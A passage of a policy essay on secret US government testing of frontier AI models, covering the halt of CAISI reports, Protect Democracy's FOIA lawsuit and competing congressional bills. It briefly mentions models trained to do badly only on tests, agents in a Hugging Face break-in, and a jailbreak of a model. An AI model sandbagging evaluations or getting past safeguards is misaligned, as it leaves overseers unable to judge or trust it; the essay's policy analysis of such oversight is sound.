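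Customers could once compare some of the companies' claims with reports by government testers. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The story cited multiple people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). The evidence for the instruction is second-hand, but what CAISI has done since is consistent with such an instruction.

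On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about the report. He praised NSA's expertise and asked officials to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, less than six weeks before the Journal's story.

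The DeepSeek reports are a good test of the argument against publishing evaluation results. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI didn't need the company's cooperation and had no confidential access to protect. Officials might still want to keep their testing methods secret, but they could publish the results and leave out the most sensitive tasks.

Budd also read the June order as letting NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If that is right, CAISI may need NSA's approval before it shares results covered by the order, even with the developer.

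ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing research. Its parent, NIST, has continued to publish work on methods, including a draft guide to building evaluations and the first scores from its AITE programme. This work helps people who run tests, but a hospital choosing between two frontier models can't use it to find out how either did in CAISI's tests.

### The lawsuit over the framework

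On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce's export control bureau. It sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not the classified benchmark or the threshold. The group did not sue NSA.

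Protect Democracy wanted a fast answer because the information goes out of date with each new model. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its lawyers asked the court to have the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and release the records by 30 September. They argued that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models are covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting statements, including one from Josh Becker, a state senator in California, where the legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

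The science office produced 132 pages by mid-September, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. According to Marcus, the pages revealed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the conversation.

On 30 October, ONCD refused on behalf of all four agencies to release any of the remaining records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that ONCD did so despite a September agreement with the group. Such agreements usually commit an agency to process records by a certain date, not to release them.

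The government must list the records it withholds and give its reasons. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
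| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, including one Commerce letter | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list is some of the best evidence of how the scheme works. It describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, and the government says the names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received. A developer therefore probably submits a list of customers, and officials tell it which ones may have the model. That supports the reports that OpenAI needed approval for its partners in June, and makes the White House's denial that it approves releases look rather narrow.

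The dates also suggest that partner clearance began before the framework existed and continued after it was finished. The list doesn't identify the models, and officials may have used "covered model" loosely in June. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing had yet happened under the scheme.

The government cited only the draft order from May as legal authority. If the four agencies searched properly, they may have no separate legal opinion justifying the framework or the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

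ONCD based its refusal on Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information. It wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", wording that falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret. But in August a White House official had suggested that the framework was unclassified, and officials had gone through it with companies.

The two can be reconciled if part of the document is classified, or if officials classified it later. The classification rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. A company that circulated notes on the framework to uncleared staff in August, believing the framework was unclassified, should now ask the White House in writing how to treat the notes.

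Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with officials. It isn't obvious how a framework that officials wrote qualifies. Exemption 4, for confidential business information, fits the customer lists much better.

Exemption 5 protects legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation. Deliberative documents normally lose that protection once officials adopt them as policy, and showing them to outside companies weakens the claim that they are internal. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had made his own request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this were "textbook public records". The government's best reply is probably that the framework was still changing, though the White House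 had called it complete.

Exemption 1 is probably the hardest to overcome, because judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security. But the government must justify each exemption and release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The judge can also read the seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November, and nobody has reported one since.

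The refusal also affects what a developer may publish about its partners. A company's own customer list isn't classified, and Anthropic named most of Glasswing's launch partners in April. But the government now claims that its messages clearing particular partners are classified, so a developer that publishes the approved list could be accused of leaking. The access agreement should state which partners the developer may name and when.

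### How much secrecy the scheme needs

Secrecy protects the test tasks and can also keep detailed results from criminals. Criminals could learn which model to use and what to attack from a report that one model was unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of hospital system. This danger shrinks once hospitals have patched those systems, so it often justifies delaying publication by months but rarely justifies permanent secrecy.

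Officials also need candour from companies. Developers have given testers unprotected models and lists of known weaknesses, and might stop if they expected the details to appear in the news. Since access is voluntary, that would be a serious loss. But UK AISI publishes results for named models and still gets early access. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of flaws that government testers found. Companies seem willing to accept publication if they can fix a flaw first and keep the technical details private.

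The weakest reason for secrecy is that the framework is still evolving, since agencies often revise published guidance. A version number and a date would be enough to prevent confusion.

The best argument for openness is that it lets outsiders find mistakes and learn from them. Protect Democracy's complaint cites the July break-in at Hugging Face. By 26 August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. Within weeks, other developers could compare those findings with their own systems, but they can't find out whether the government's framework tests for the same failure.

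Protect Democracy also fears favouritism. Allen argues that the administration has a record of using regulatory power to pit companies against one another and retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how their technology is used. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Neither offered evidence that officials had chosen partners corruptly. The withheld messages could confirm or dispel the suspicion.

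A secret test also does little for public confidence. A hospital, for example, can't take much comfort from a review if it doesn't know what the reviewers looked for. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", according to Forlini. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

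A few people with clearances can check the classified work, including NSA's inspector general and the House and Senate intelligence committees, which oversee the agency. They could examine whether the director followed the rules and treated companies alike, though they would need technical help to judge the benchmark itself. But according to the complaint, Congress had not seen the framework by September.

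The White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to engage external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the September accord, these auditors examine the companies' own controls, but not NSA's test or the government's choice of partners.

### Secret tests with public rules

Many critics would accept a compromise in which the tests stay classified and the government publishes the procedure, the criteria and the outcomes. This position follows from Chilson's distinction between the benchmark and the programme, and Protect Democracy based its lawsuit on it. Payton also thought the government could have both national security and transparency.

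The procedure is the easiest part to publish. It includes who receives an application, how long officials have to answer, when the 30 days start and stop, and who can extend them. Publishing it would settle some basic misunderstandings. For example, Protect Democracy's lawyers describe the government's 30 days as exclusive access, although the June order doesn't use that word. A developer that wants UK AISI to test at the same time needs to know whether the government's access is exclusive.

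The criteria are harder to publish because the threshold for hacking ability can't be public if it is to stay classified, although the rules for trusted partners can be. Officials could still describe the threshold in general terms, for instance as a model's ability to complete a long intrusion without human help. Developers would then learn which of their own tests to take seriously, and attackers would learn little that they couldn't get from AISI's reports.

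Outcomes raise the hardest problem, because they can gradually reveal the threshold. Suppose the government announced that a model averaging 22 steps in AISI's 32-step simulated attack was covered and one averaging 16 was not. If NSA's test ranked the models similarly, outsiders could infer that the threshold lay between them. After ten such announcements, they might know it quite precisely.

Letting developers know roughly where the threshold lies is less harmful than it sounds. A developer that wanted to stay just below it would have to make its model worse at hacking, which reduces the danger the government is worried about. The main risk is that a developer trains its model to do badly only on tests. Officials already have to guard against that, and knowing the approximate threshold makes such cheating only a little easier.

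If officials announced a designation before a model's release, they would tell thieves which company had an unreleased model worth stealing. Officials could instead wait until general release, then publish a short notice with the model's version, the test dates, the decision and an unclassified reason for it. They could also publish yearly totals, including the number of models tested, models designated and tests that took longer than 30 days.

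The totals would be useful even if every individual result stayed secret. If one company's models waited 60 days on average and its rivals' waited 20, Congress would have a reason to ask why. Officials would have to break the figures down by company, at least for the intelligence committees, because an overall average would hide the difference.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would therefore give a civilian department the power to block dangerous models, which the June order does not give to anyone.

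The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four other members (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, who announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

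Anthropic has also circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. In the table, "at present" refers to the export controls that Commerce used in June.

| | Who can block a release | On what showing | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | Commerce, for foreign users | A letter, which in June gave no reasons | Secret threshold and unpublished framework |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator in Commerce | That the model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
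| MONITOR Act | A regulator in Commerce | None at first, since a model can't be released without approval | Licensing of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A regulator in Commerce | That the model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some harm that models do |
| Anthropic's text | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | No licence for evaluators |

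The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's text differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the Act, a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Under Anthropic's text, the developer can release the model unless the government persuades a judge to block the release.

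In the dispute over Fable 5, the MONITOR Act would have required officials to approve the model before 9 June, and Amazon's jailbreak would then have raised the question of whether to withdraw that approval. Under Anthropic's text, the government would have had to convince a judge that the jailbreak created an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would probably have lost, because Anthropic had evidence that much weaker models could produce the same exploit.

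Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is plausible, because Commerce can currently act with a single letter, even if the letter's legality is doubtful. The bill would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

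Anthropic is right that a judge should be involved, but "imminent" is a poor standard for a model nobody has used yet, because officials could rarely show before a launch that a catastrophe was about to happen. A better rule might let the regulator pause a release for two or three weeks on its own authority, then require it to justify any longer delay to a court.

The three congressional bills would probably improve court review even without such a rule, because an order blocking a model, unlike an NSA designation, would clearly have legal effect. Unless the bill said otherwise, the developer could challenge the order under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the regulator would have to defend its reasons and evidence.

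The July version of the FRONTIER Act was fairly specific about disclosure by developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short descriptions of a model and its risks), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill unusually promising and noted that the July version would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. By December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws, so developers would still have to follow California's rules on what to publish.

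Duties on developers don't make the government more open, though. A Commerce regulator could still use a classified test and withhold its findings under the same exemptions ONCD has claimed. The simplest remedy would be a clause requiring the regulator to publish every decision to block or approve a model, with unclassified reasons, and send the classified part to the intelligence committees.

The SAFE AI Act draft would give officials the most direct view of companies, because its evaluators would work inside them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could notice a problem months before a final test, but they might come to depend on the company's goodwill, as bank examiners sometimes do. Public reports would help outsiders judge whether the evaluators had stayed independent.

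None of this will help a developer soon. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so mid-2028 at the earliest, even if the next Congress passed it at once. A company that plans to release a model in 2027 should therefore use its own access agreement to settle what it may publish.
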